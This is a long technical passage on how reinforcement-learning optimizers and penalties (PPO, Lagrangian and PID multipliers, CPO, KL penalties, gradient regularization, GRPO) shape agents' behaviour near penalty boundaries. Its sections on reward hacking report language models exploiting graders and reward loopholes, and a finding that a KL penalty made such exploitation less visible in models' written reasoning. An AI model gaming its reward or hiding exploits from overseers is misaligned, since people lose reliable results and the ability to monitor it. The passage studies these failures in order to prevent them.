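In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) tested the popular belief that PPO works well because it avoids steps that ruin a policy. They trained agents in 27 common environments, including Atari games and simulated robots, and measured the expected return at points along the policy gradient. In almost every environment they found occasional cliffs, where the return held steady or rose for a short distance and then dropped sharply.

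The experiment compared PPO with A2C, a simpler policy gradient method without clipping, starting from 12 saved policies whose gradient pointed towards a cliff and 12 whose gradient did not. Each run trained a policy for 2,048 environment steps and measured its return over 1,000 episodes before and after. This was done ten times per policy, and the comparison was repeated at eight combinations of learning rate and batch length.

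A2C lost between 0.3% and 8.5% of its return on the cliff policies at every setting. On the other policies it gained between 0.2% and 4.4%, apart from one loss of 0.3%. PPO never lost more than 0.2% on the cliff policies and never gained more than 0.4% on the others. It may have avoided the drops because its policy hardly moved in such a short test, but the experiment didn't measure how far each policy moved. Sullivan and colleagues did not determine which part of PPO was responsible, and its other implementation details could matter as much as the clip.

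These cliffs also differ from penalty cliffs. They are places where a small change in the network's parameters sharply lowers the return, for example because a robot falls over. A penalty cliff is a boundary in the agent's behaviour, and crossing it brings a penalty. It can produce a cliff in the parameters too if the policy has little randomness. But Sullivan and colleagues did not test oversight boundaries, so PPO's advantage in their experiment is not direct evidence of how far an agent stays from one.

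### A penalty that works like a price

Another approach adjusts the penalty during training. Designers separate the cost of unsafe behaviour from the reward, then train the agent to maximise reward while keeping the expected cost at or below a limit d. In the running example, suppose each crossing has a cost of 1, d is 0.05 and there is no other penalty. At σ = 5 the best mean is then about 41.8, where the agent crosses exactly 5% of the time. The agent crosses as often as the limit allows because more caution would reduce its reward.

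A fixed penalty can be hard to choose. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe area. The robot incurred very high safety costs with a penalty coefficient of 1, and never learned to earn any reward with a coefficient of 5.

Lagrangian methods adjust the coefficient, λ, automatically. The agent maximizes reward minus λ times cost, and after each measurement the algorithm changes λ:

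λ_new = max(0, λ_old + K · (measured cost − d))

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares λ to a learned price of violation. λ rises while the cost is over budget and can fall when it is under. In the running example with a 5% allowance, the right λ is about 48.5.

The difficulty is that the price responds late. Suppose the limit is 25 and K is 0.1. Learning the task adds 4 to the cost at every update, and each unit of λ takes 1 off. At λ = 4 the two would balance. If the cost starts at 25 and λ at 0, training goes like this:

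| Update | Cost | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 37.8 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 24.6 | 8.0 |
| 15 | 12.2 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 25.8 | 0.1 |

λ rises for as long as the cost is over the limit. By the time the cost is back at 25, λ is about 8, twice what is needed, and it pushes the cost far below the limit. λ then falls almost to zero and the cycle starts again. A real agent's rewards and costs do not change in such straight lines, which can damp the swings.

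Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized this pattern from control engineering. The usual update is integral control, which reacts only to the accumulated error. They added the two other terms of a standard PID controller:

λ = max(0, K_P · (cost − d) + K_I · (accumulated excess) + K_D · (latest rise in cost))

The proportional term, with weight K_P, reacts to the current excess at once. The derivative term, with weight K_D, reacts when the cost is rising, even if it is still below the limit. In the example above, adding a proportional term with K_P = 0.5 lowers the peak from 37.8 to 30.8, and the cost falls to 26.2 by update 10 without dropping below the limit.

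The experiments used PPO on simulated robots, with cost limits between 25 and 200. With the ordinary update, the cost overshot the limit or oscillated in most environments. Raising the integral gain K_I reduced the swings but also the reward, because the penalty weight λ jumped between extremes. Adding a proportional term damped most of the swings over a wide range of settings and kept the reward high. A derivative term could remove the overshoot and slow the cost's approach to the limit.

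This is unusually direct evidence that the optimizer affects how agents behave at a limit. Only the rule for updating λ changed, with the same reward, cost and limit, yet the agents exceeded the limit by different amounts during training. Both rules are designed to find the best policy within the limit, so the effect is on the policies the agents pass through on the way there.

But the benefit of PID control may depend on the setting. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between TRPO with a PID multiplier and TRPO with an ordinary one, even after considerable tuning.

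### Planning each step around the limit

Achiam and colleagues' Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) recalculates the multiplier λ from scratch at each update, which avoids the lag of adjusting it gradually. Each update maximizes the surrogate reward while keeping the predicted cost at or below d and the KL divergence from the current policy at or below δ. If no step within the KL limit satisfies the cost limit, the update only lowers the cost.

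Predictions can be wrong, so Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on the cost after an update:

J_C(new) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1−γ)²

J_C is the expected discounted cost, and ε_C is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the possible excess is 1,400 times ε_C. If each time step costs at most 1, the discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless ε_C is below about 0.07. Halving the possible excess requires dividing δ by four. The practical algorithm also approximates the update, which weakens the guarantee further.

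In experiments, CPO did much better than this worst case. On simple tasks it brought the cost almost exactly to the limit and held it there. A Lagrangian method with the same trust region usually ended within the limit but exceeded it during training. With the four-legged robot, this method stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and the cost shot up. The trust region limited each step but did not prevent this, because learning to run raised the cost faster than λ could rise.

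### Safety Gym and later benchmarks

The ranking reversed in 2019 in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In that paper, Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. Some hazards are circles on the floor. A robot incurs a cost of 1 for each time step it spends inside a circle and none outside, so the edges resemble small penalty cliffs. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the researchers set the limit at an average cost of 25 per episode.

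They trained five algorithms in 18 environments with three seeds each. The table gives the averages relative to plain PPO, which had no information about costs.

| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
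| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

TRPO, which has an explicit trust region, had the same safety costs over training as PPO, which only uses clipping. Adding a Lagrange multiplier to either algorithm changed its costs far more. CPO exceeded the cost limit in nearly all environments, which Ray and colleagues attribute to approximation errors on harder tasks. They had also left out the learned failure predictor that Achiam and colleagues used to give CPO a safety margin.

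The multiplier also reduced reward. With a four-legged robot, PPO with a multiplier earned none of plain PPO's reward, and TRPO with a multiplier earned about 5% of it. An agent that doesn't learn to walk seldom enters a hazard, so some of the low costs may reflect failure at the task.

Later results are less favourable to multipliers. In tests for *SteinGate* (2026), PPO and TRPO with multipliers kept exceeding the cost limit. CPO and a variant called RCPO also stayed close to the limit or above it in four tasks from Safety Gymnasium, Safety Gym's successor. All the CPO variants tested used the same kind of trust region, but their behaviour differed substantially, so the safety mechanism must account for much of the difference.

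Researchers are still trying to reduce the swings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) tests another type of controller against ordinary and PID multipliers. *CSPO* (2026) compares methods on nine tasks, partly by how fast an agent recovers after breaking a limit. Some recent work also removes the allowance for crossings. *SB-TRPO* (2025), for example, set the cost limit to 0 for all ten competing methods.

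### Violations during training and afterwards

A policy that ends up safe can still have been unsafe during training. In the Safety Gym results, PPO with a multiplier ended with 3% of plain PPO's excess cost, but its total cost over training was 25% of plain PPO's. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the total includes costs that the limit allows. Still, the training total matters to anyone who trains a robot in a real building, while someone who trains in a simulator may need only the final figure.

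Averages over training can hide violations too. In the numerical example above, the cost averages exactly the limit of 25.0 over 20 updates but exceeds it in nine of them. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of their measure. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, part of the documentation for a safe reinforcement learning software library, therefore considers both the largest violation and how often a run stays below the limit. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) tracked the share of episodes that broke the constraint, using five seeds. In two of four tasks, its method's violation rate fell rapidly early in training and then stayed low, so testing only the final policy would have missed the early violations.

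A single policy can have a low average cost but very high costs in some episodes. During training on one driving task in *Saute RL*, TRPO with a PID multiplier had an average cost of 13.7 per episode, but one episode in ten cost 48 or more and one in a hundred cost 83 or more. TRPO with the ordinary multiplier had a higher average, 16.7, but one episode in a hundred cost 64 or more. A limit on the expected cost doesn't forbid such episodes. If one crossing can do serious harm, the designers need a limit on individual episodes or actions.

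### Are smaller steps enough?

In the running example, small updates keep the agent from becoming unsafe in a single step. With δ = 0.01, shifting the mean can raise the chance of crossing by at most about 5.6 percentage points per update. If a person checks the policy after every update, small steps give them more time to notice a drift, but the agent then stays safe because the person stops the run.

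Small steps also protect an agent from a single oversized update that could strand it on the wrong side of the boundary. With σ = 5 and a penalty of 100, the mean would need 29 full steps in the wrong direction under the same limit to move from its best value of 39.8 to the point of no return near 60.

None of this helps when the reward favours crossing the boundary. Achiam and colleagues ran plain TRPO to check that the best unconstrained behaviour broke the limits, and it did. Small steps only delay that result, whereas a KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy would change the optimum.

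Smaller steps can increase the number of crossings. Suppose an agent with σ = 5 starts at a mean of 55, where it crosses on 84% of its draws and the gradient points back towards safety. With δ = 0.01, it needs 8 updates to bring the mean below 50. With δ = 0.0001, it needs 71 updates, and during nearly all of them it crosses on more than half its draws.

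## Does a KL penalty stop agents from exploiting a flawed reward?

A KL penalty keeps pulling the policy back towards one fixed reference policy, unlike a trust region. The reference policy rarely exploits the flawed reward, so designers hope that a policy close to it will rarely do so either. Whether this works depends on how much reward the exploit yields, how often the reference policy produces it, and the penalty's weight β.

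### The policy that the penalty favours

For a reward R(x), where x is a possible behaviour, training maximizes

E[R(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The best policy has an exact formula:

π*(x) = π_ref(x) · exp(R(x)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective can be rewritten in terms of π* as β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the maximum is at π = π*. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the reference policy towards high-reward responses.

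He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, write the same result as a ratio between two behaviours. The odds of one against the other are their odds under the reference policy, multiplied by exp(difference in reward / β). Suppose the reference policy exploits the reward once in 1,000 attempts, and the exploit earns 1 more than honest work. The best policy then exploits it this often:

| Weight β | Odds multiplied by | Share of exploits |
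|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% |

The share passes one half at a β of about 0.145. For an exploit that the reference policy produces once in a million attempts, it passes one half at a β of about 0.072. Making the exploit a thousand times rarer therefore only halves the β at which this happens. An exploit with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero, but language models give nearly every sequence of words some tiny probability.

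The formula depends on the proxy reward and the reference probability but not on the true reward, so the penalty holds back a real improvement as much as an exploit that is equally rare and has the same proxy reward. He and colleagues, who train image generators, try to avoid this by penalizing only about 10% of each batch. They select images that the proxy ranks much higher than two other reward models do, much as the targeted audits covered answers on which two proxies disagreed. They report less exploitation without the slower learning that a penalty on every image causes.

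### The penalty near a cliff

In the running example, with σ = 2 and a reference mean of 30, the KL divergence is (μ − 30)²/8. Raising the mean by one unit adds 1 to the reward, while the penalty increases at a rate of β(μ − 30)/4 per unit. Without a cliff, the two rates are equal at μ = 30 + 4/β, which is where the mean settles.

| Weight β | Best mean without a cliff | Best mean with a cliff at 50 |
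|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40 | 40.0 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 44.2 |
| 0.1 | 70 | 44.7 |
| 0 | top of the range | 45.1 |

At β = 0.4 the KL penalty holds the agent at 40, whether the line is at 50, at 90 or absent. At β = 0.1 the cliff stops the agent instead, and removing the KL penalty would move the mean by only 0.4.

These numbers assume that the policy is always a bell curve. If it could take any shape, the formula for π* would apply directly. At β = 0.1, π* is a bell curve centred on 70 with almost everything above 50 cut off. What remains is concentrated just below 50, on average about 0.2 below it. A weak KL penalty therefore lets a flexible agent concentrate its policy just below a boundary.

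The KL penalty can also change whether crossing the line is the better choice. When inspectors caught only 40% of crossings, an agent without a KL penalty did best by going to 100. With β = 0.1, the best mean above the line is 70, which earns 70 in reward but loses 40 to expected fines and 20 to the KL penalty, leaving 10. Staying near 45 leaves about 42. Crossing becomes the better choice again only if β falls below roughly 0.025.

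### What the penalty did to the true reward

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers used the score from a single 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained smaller models on its judgements to serve as proxies. They then trained language models against the proxies with PPO and tracked both scores. The proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward rose and then fell, a pattern they call overoptimization.

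With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, this curve fitted the gold reward in the reinforcement learning runs:

R(d) = d · (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Proxies trained on more data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fitted methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model, so overoptimization doesn't require one.

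Gao and colleagues had set the KL penalty to zero in these runs. When they varied its weight, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the starting model. Penalized runs stopped moving sooner, and Gao and colleagues compare this effect to early stopping, in which engineers end a run before it deteriorates. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. The researchers warn that the result may be sensitive to other training settings.

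If the comparison holds, a KL penalty helps by limiting how far the policy moves from the reference policy, but the designers still have to know where to set that limit. To find the point where the true reward peaks, they need to be able to measure it.

Gao and colleagues also noticed that PPO's limit on each update, which indirectly slows drift away from the starting model, seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty. They did not know why.

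Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how large a distance the preference data can support. They model responses as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. With a KL budget K and M comparisons between pairs of responses, no policy can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of responses that could answer a given prompt. The running example reaches the first of these limits exactly. Moving the mean from 30 to 40 with σ = 2 uses a KL of 12.5, and 2 × √25 is 10. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget cannot raise the limit on the true reward, and further optimization risks exploiting the proxy. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend that the budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

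Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best achievable gold reward followed √log M closely, although for the smallest proxy the fit was statistically no better than with log M. They did not train any policies with reinforcement learning. Instead, one of their two methods sampled 8,192 responses per prompt and reweighted them with the formula for π*, which approximates the optimum directly. Scarce data therefore limits the gold reward even at the objective's optimum, so a better optimizer would not remove the limit.

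A KL budget is also a poor guide to how often a policy will cross a particular boundary. If a policy raises the share of attempts that cross the boundary from 0.1% to 10% and changes nothing else, its KL from the reference is only about 0.37. Gao and colleagues note more generally that very small, targeted changes can alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget, while other changes increase KL without affecting any reward.

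The penalty can also make exploits harder to notice. In June 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that language models learned to exploit their tests with and without a KL penalty, but that their written reasoning revealed less of this exploitation when the penalty was used.

### Rare errors of enormous size

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a KL penalty can fail completely for some kinds of error in the reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as the true reward V plus an error X. Whether the penalty can fail this way depends on how fast very large errors become rare under the reference policy. The chance that X exceeds t falls at least exponentially as t grows if the error is light-tailed, and more slowly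 than any exponential if it is heavy-tailed.

The proof constructs a policy that almost always copies the reference policy but, with a small probability c/t, produces behaviour with an error above t. This adds at least about c to the average proxy reward, whatever t is. The table shows the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy for c = 10. The heavy-tailed error exceeds t with probability 1/t², and the light-tailed error with probability e^(−t).

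| Error size t | Probability that the new policy gives it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain in proxy reward requires almost no KL divergence. Increasing c as well can make the proxy reward arbitrarily high while the KL stays close to zero. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference must have nearly the same average true reward, so it is no more useful than the model before training despite its enormous proxy reward. Choosing a larger β doesn't help, because there is almost no divergence to penalize.

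If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the best policy's true reward instead grows without limit as β shrinks towards zero. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent of the true reward.

They looked for heavy tails in two reward models by scoring tens of thousands of text samples and by searching for inputs with unusually high scores. The results mostly looked light-tailed. A policy that used the best input from the search 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13.35 from the reference policy and gained less than 0.03 in reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post on the same proof, argues that heavy tails are more likely when the reward depends on outcomes in the world, such as an agent's wealth.

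The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may never find one. Kwa and colleagues write that the outcome depends on the training dynamics. The KL could shrink to zero and produce the failure, but they think it more likely that reward and KL both grow, which leaves room for the true reward to rise too. A reader of the post objected that an agent can learn the extreme behaviour only by trying it in training, and that such large rewards would stand out in the logs. The person who replied accepted this for current methods but worried that future agents might work out such behaviour without first trying it.

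Limiting the reward prevents the problem. If rewards span a range of at most B, the formula for π* implies that no behaviour can become more than exp(B/β) times as likely as under the reference policy. With B = 1 and β = 0.5, that factor is about 7.4. The post suggests capping this factor directly instead. The running example avoids this failure because its reward never exceeds 100.

### Where the agent ends up

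A KL penalty usually compares the probabilities of actions. In a long task, a small change in one action can lead to very different situations. Suppose an agent reaches a junction and then takes 999 more steps. The reference policy turns into a dangerous corridor 1% of the time and the new policy 10% of the time, but otherwise they act identically. The KL at the junction is 0.14, or 0.00014 per step on average. Yet the agent spends ten times as much time in the corridor. If each step in the corridor gives more reward, the agent collects the extra reward on nearly every step but incurs the penalty only at the junction.

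*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore penalizes changes in the occupancy measure, the share of time a policy spends in each combination of state and action. One of its examples is a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward counts the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step keeps its action probabilities close to those of the reference policy, but over time the patient's blood sugar leaves the healthy range.

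They also replace KL with the χ² divergence, which is the average of (new occupancy / reference occupancy − 1) under the new policy. It grows much faster than KL when a policy visits situations that the reference rarely reaches. In the corridor example, the KL between the two occupancy measures is about 0.14 and the χ² is about 0.82.

This choice comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and measure all gains in standard deviations under that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

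gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

With r = 0.6, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1.25, the true reward must rise by at least 0.18. With χ² = 2, the lower bound is negative, so the true reward could fall. They also proved that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a general guarantee of this kind.

The table shows the median true reward across five seeds in their experiments, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, so numbers closer to zero are better in the first three rows.

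| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin pump (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The ordinary KL penalty prevented the worst exploitation in all four tasks, but in the pandemic and insulin tasks it did so by keeping the agent's performance roughly at that of the reference policy. The occupancy penalty allowed real improvement, most clearly with the insulin pump. For a chatbot that writes a single response, the two approaches are equivalent because the text so far already records every action. In the chatbot task, χ² scored 16.94 and KL scored 16.81, a difference within the noise.

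In the gridworld, Laidlaw and colleagues' agents scored only 8.54 when trained directly on the true reward, but 9.17 when trained on the flawed proxy with an occupancy penalty. Training on the true reward should give the highest score, so at least one of these runs stopped short of its optimum. Differences between the methods can therefore come from how well training went as well as from the objectives themselves.

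Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, drop the assumption that the proxy's particular flaws are known. They consider every reward function with correlation r to the proxy under the reference policy, find the one that makes the current policy look worst, and train the policy to do as well as possible against it. This leads to a tighter guarantee:

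gain in true reward ≥ r · (gain in proxy reward) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (gain in proxy reward)²)

With the numbers used above, the lower bound rises from 0.18 to 0.20.

They also found a weakness in how the original method worked in practice. It needs a second network, called a discriminator, to estimate how much more often the new policy visits a situation than the reference policy does. Laidlaw and colleagues updated this network only a few times per round, and the resulting policies still visited situations that the reference policy never reached. Training the discriminator longer reduced these visits, although the intended objective was the same. How closely the optimizer followed that objective therefore affected whether agents entered these unfamiliar situations.

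The new method had the best worst-case rewards across the test tasks, which is less surprising given that it trains for the worst case. Its true rewards were similar to those of the other methods. When Liu and colleagues calculated worst-case rewards, they left out trajectories with situations that the reference policy never visited, and they reported the share of such situations separately. In practice nobody knows r exactly, and Liu and colleagues have no principled way to choose it. Laidlaw and colleagues had selected their penalty weights by looking at the true reward, which designers normally can't do.

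### Flat and sharp optima

Other methods leave the reward alone and try to change which solution training finds. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the idea that exploits often sit on narrow peaks of the proxy reward, where small changes to the policy would lose most of the gain. They maximize

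J − γ · ‖∇J‖²

where J is the expected proxy reward, ‖∇J‖ is the size of its gradient and γ sets the strength of the new term. This pushes training away from steep regions.

They argue that flatness should help because, at a flat peak in the network's parameters, the reward also changes slowly between similar actions. If the true reward changes slowly too, the proxy must be wrong when it gives two similar actions very different rewards. A policy on a flat peak produces few such pairs, so the proxy should be more accurate there.

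The added term can change the formal objective without changing its optimum, because it subtracts nothing from the objective at a peak where the gradient is zero. In the running example, the best mean stays at 39.8 for σ = 5.

But the argument applies poorly to oversight boundaries, because it depends on the true reward having no sudden jumps, and a penalty cliff is a deliberate jump. Flatness doesn't indicate safety in the running example either, because the region far beyond the line is also flat. An agent that starts at a mean of 55 has to cross the steepest part of the slope to get back to safety. With γ = 1, the new term outweighs the reward and pushes the mean up to about 59.5, where it stays, with 97% of draws crossing the line. With γ below about 0.5, the agent still returns to safety.

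Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour a flat but wrong solution, though they did not observe this. Their proof assumes Gaussian policies and continuous actions, while language models choose between discrete tokens. The case for using the method on language models therefore rests mostly on experiments.

In those experiments, the researchers tuned the strength of each method and trained Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The AlpacaFarm columns show how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer. The last column shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, for models whose main training reward came from another language model grading their answers.

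| Method | AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, 3B | GSM8K, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 67.8% |

The mathematics result is the clearest evidence about exploitation, because researchers can check the answers. Without regularization, the model learned to satisfy the grader and lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. The KL penalty and gradient regularization both prevented this, but the model improved more with gradient regularization. In a similar run with a smaller model, the gradient grew as the exploitation began.

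### Resetting the reference policy

Ackermann et al. also tested reference resets, which replace the reference policy with the current one at regular intervals. He et al. use a similar method for images so that an outdated reference doesn't keep the model from improving.

The formula for π* predicts that resets should weaken the protection. Each round multiplies the odds of an exploit by exp(lead/β), so after i rounds the best policy is the same as with a single penalty of weight β/i. For the exploit with a reference probability of 0.001, a lead of 1 and β = 0.5, the probability would rise to 0.7%, 5%, 29%, 75% and 96% over five rounds.

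The experiments gave different results. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and measured how often a gold reward model scored the models' summaries higher than the reference summaries.

| Model | Fixed KL penalty | With reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

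Resets helped in three of the four cases. If they worked only by weakening the penalty, a smaller fixed β should have done just as well. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, no fixed β the researchers tried matched the resets. This is strong evidence for an effect of training dynamics, because the two approaches have the same optimum in theory. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the effect to flatness. The gradient spiked after each reset. Once the reward had levelled off, the gradient shrank, and so did the proxy's errors on the model's current answers. Resets also require many more gradient steps. The summarization task had no oversight boundary, so the result concerns exploitation in general.

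Resets did not help with DPO, a method that learns from preferences without a reward model. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this is because there are no sharp reward-model peaks to avoid.

### Keeping updates in trusted directions

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict the direction of each update. Before reinforcement learning, they train the model briefly on clean examples and record how its weights change. Singular value decomposition breaks this change into directions ordered by importance, and the method keeps the top few. The number kept is called the rank. During reinforcement learning, the method removes every part of the gradient outside these directions. The proxy reward and the KL weight, 0.001, stay the same.

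The restriction was based on a pattern in earlier runs. Between steps 20 and 80, the main direction of change had a similarity of about 0.8 (where 1 means identical) in a clean run, and about 0.2 lower in a run that learned an exploit.

Deng and colleagues tested the method on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics problems with a loophole in the reward. With ordinary training, the proxy reward rose to nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps, a sign that the model was using the loophole. With rank 1, it had not reached that level after 400 steps. With ranks 5 and 10, it stayed below that level for about 200 steps. They also measured the true reward, which excluded the loophole.

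| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions, rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions, rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted directions, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Gradient regularization only delayed the collapse here, so its success in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments does not extend to every loophole. All of these runs also used a small KL penalty, which did not prevent the collapse.

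The reward was identical in every run, so it cannot explain the differences in the table. But the clean examples gave the restricted runs information that the others lacked about how to solve the problems honestly, and the restriction put some policies out of reach, possibly including those that use the loophole. A low rank also limits what the model can learn from the reward. Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary, and it covers one model and one kind of loophole. The rank-1 model had not adopted the exploit by step 400, but it might have done so later.

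## Can the advantage estimator change which threshold an agent learns?

The usual estimators leave the optimum unchanged only if their gradient is correct on average, and one of the most popular fails this condition. In *Abstention as an Action*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) worked out how this affects a language model that can either answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −λ and abstaining earns 0. Abstaining resembles handing a decision to a person, and λ determines how sure the model should be before it acts alone. They also found a separate failure, in which a model trained with a sound estimator learns to refuse questions it can answer.

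### The threshold that the reward implies

If an answer is right with probability q, answering earns on average

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

The expected value of answering is positive when q exceeds λ/(1+λ), a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. With λ = 4.5, the threshold is 0.82. Answering then gains an average of 0.45 on a question that the model gets right 90% of the time and loses an average of 0.93 on one that it gets right 65% of the time.

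### How group normalization removes the penalty

GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, samples a group of responses to the same prompt. Like RLOO, it compares each reward with an average from the group, but it then divides by the group's standard deviation:

A = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Suppose a group of eight contains one answer, with reward r, and seven abstentions, with reward 0. The mean reward is r/8, so the answer's reward differs from the mean by 7r/8. The standard deviation is |r|√7/8. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation cancels the size of r, so the answer's advantage is √7, or about 2.65, if it is correct and about −2.65 if it is wrong.

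| Penalty λ | RLOO, correct and wrong | GRPO, correct and wrong | Threshold, RLOO | Threshold, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 and −1 | +2.65 and −2.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4.5 | +1 and −4.5 | +2.65 and −2.65 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | +1 and −9 | +2.65 and −2.65 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Some software computes the standard deviation slightly differently, which changes 2.65 to 2.47, but λ still cancels.

The penalty disappears only when a group contains a single answer. With one correct answer, one wrong answer and six abstentions, the advantages at λ = 4.5 are +0.92 for the correct answer and −2.59 for the wrong one. When the model averages less than about one answer per group, most groups that contain any answers contain only one. When answers are more common and groups are large, GRPO pushes the model in the intended direction.

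For questions with an accuracy between 0.5 and 0.82, GRPO therefore discourages answers while they are common and encourages them once they are rare. If the model can adjust each question separately, it ends up answering a question with an accuracy of 0.65 about 38% of the time in groups of eight. It shouldn't answer such a question at all, because answering loses 0.93 on average. Che and colleagues showed that this answering rate falls roughly in proportion as group size increases.

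Under GRPO, a harsher penalty has a limited effect even when groups contain several answers. In one of their calculations, raising λ from 1 to 50 made the push towards abstaining 87 times stronger under the plain policy gradient, but only about twice as strong under GRPO.

They tested the theory on a small decision rule with four parameters, which read a signal from a frozen 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used groups of 64 and 256 and penalties of 1, 4 and 9. When answers were rare, λ made no difference to the push at any point they measured. The answering rate below which this happened fell by a factor of 3.79 when the groups were four times larger, close to the predicted factor of 4. Their experiments with complete language models used RLOO, so they don't show such a model learning a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.82.

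Dividing by the standard deviation has other side effects. *The Overthinker's DIET* (2025) derives one for a penalty on long responses. After normalization, the penalty's influence depends on the question's difficulty, so the designers' chosen weight no longer controls it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that GRPO gives extra weight to the easiest and hardest questions. In large groups, a small gain in success rate counts five times as much on a question with 1% success as on one with 50%. Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, weights the two gains equally.

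### Resampling does not restore the penalty

If every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero. At an answering rate of 0.1%, this happens in the 99.2% of groups of eight that contain only abstentions. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards such groups and keeps sampling until it has enough groups with differing rewards.

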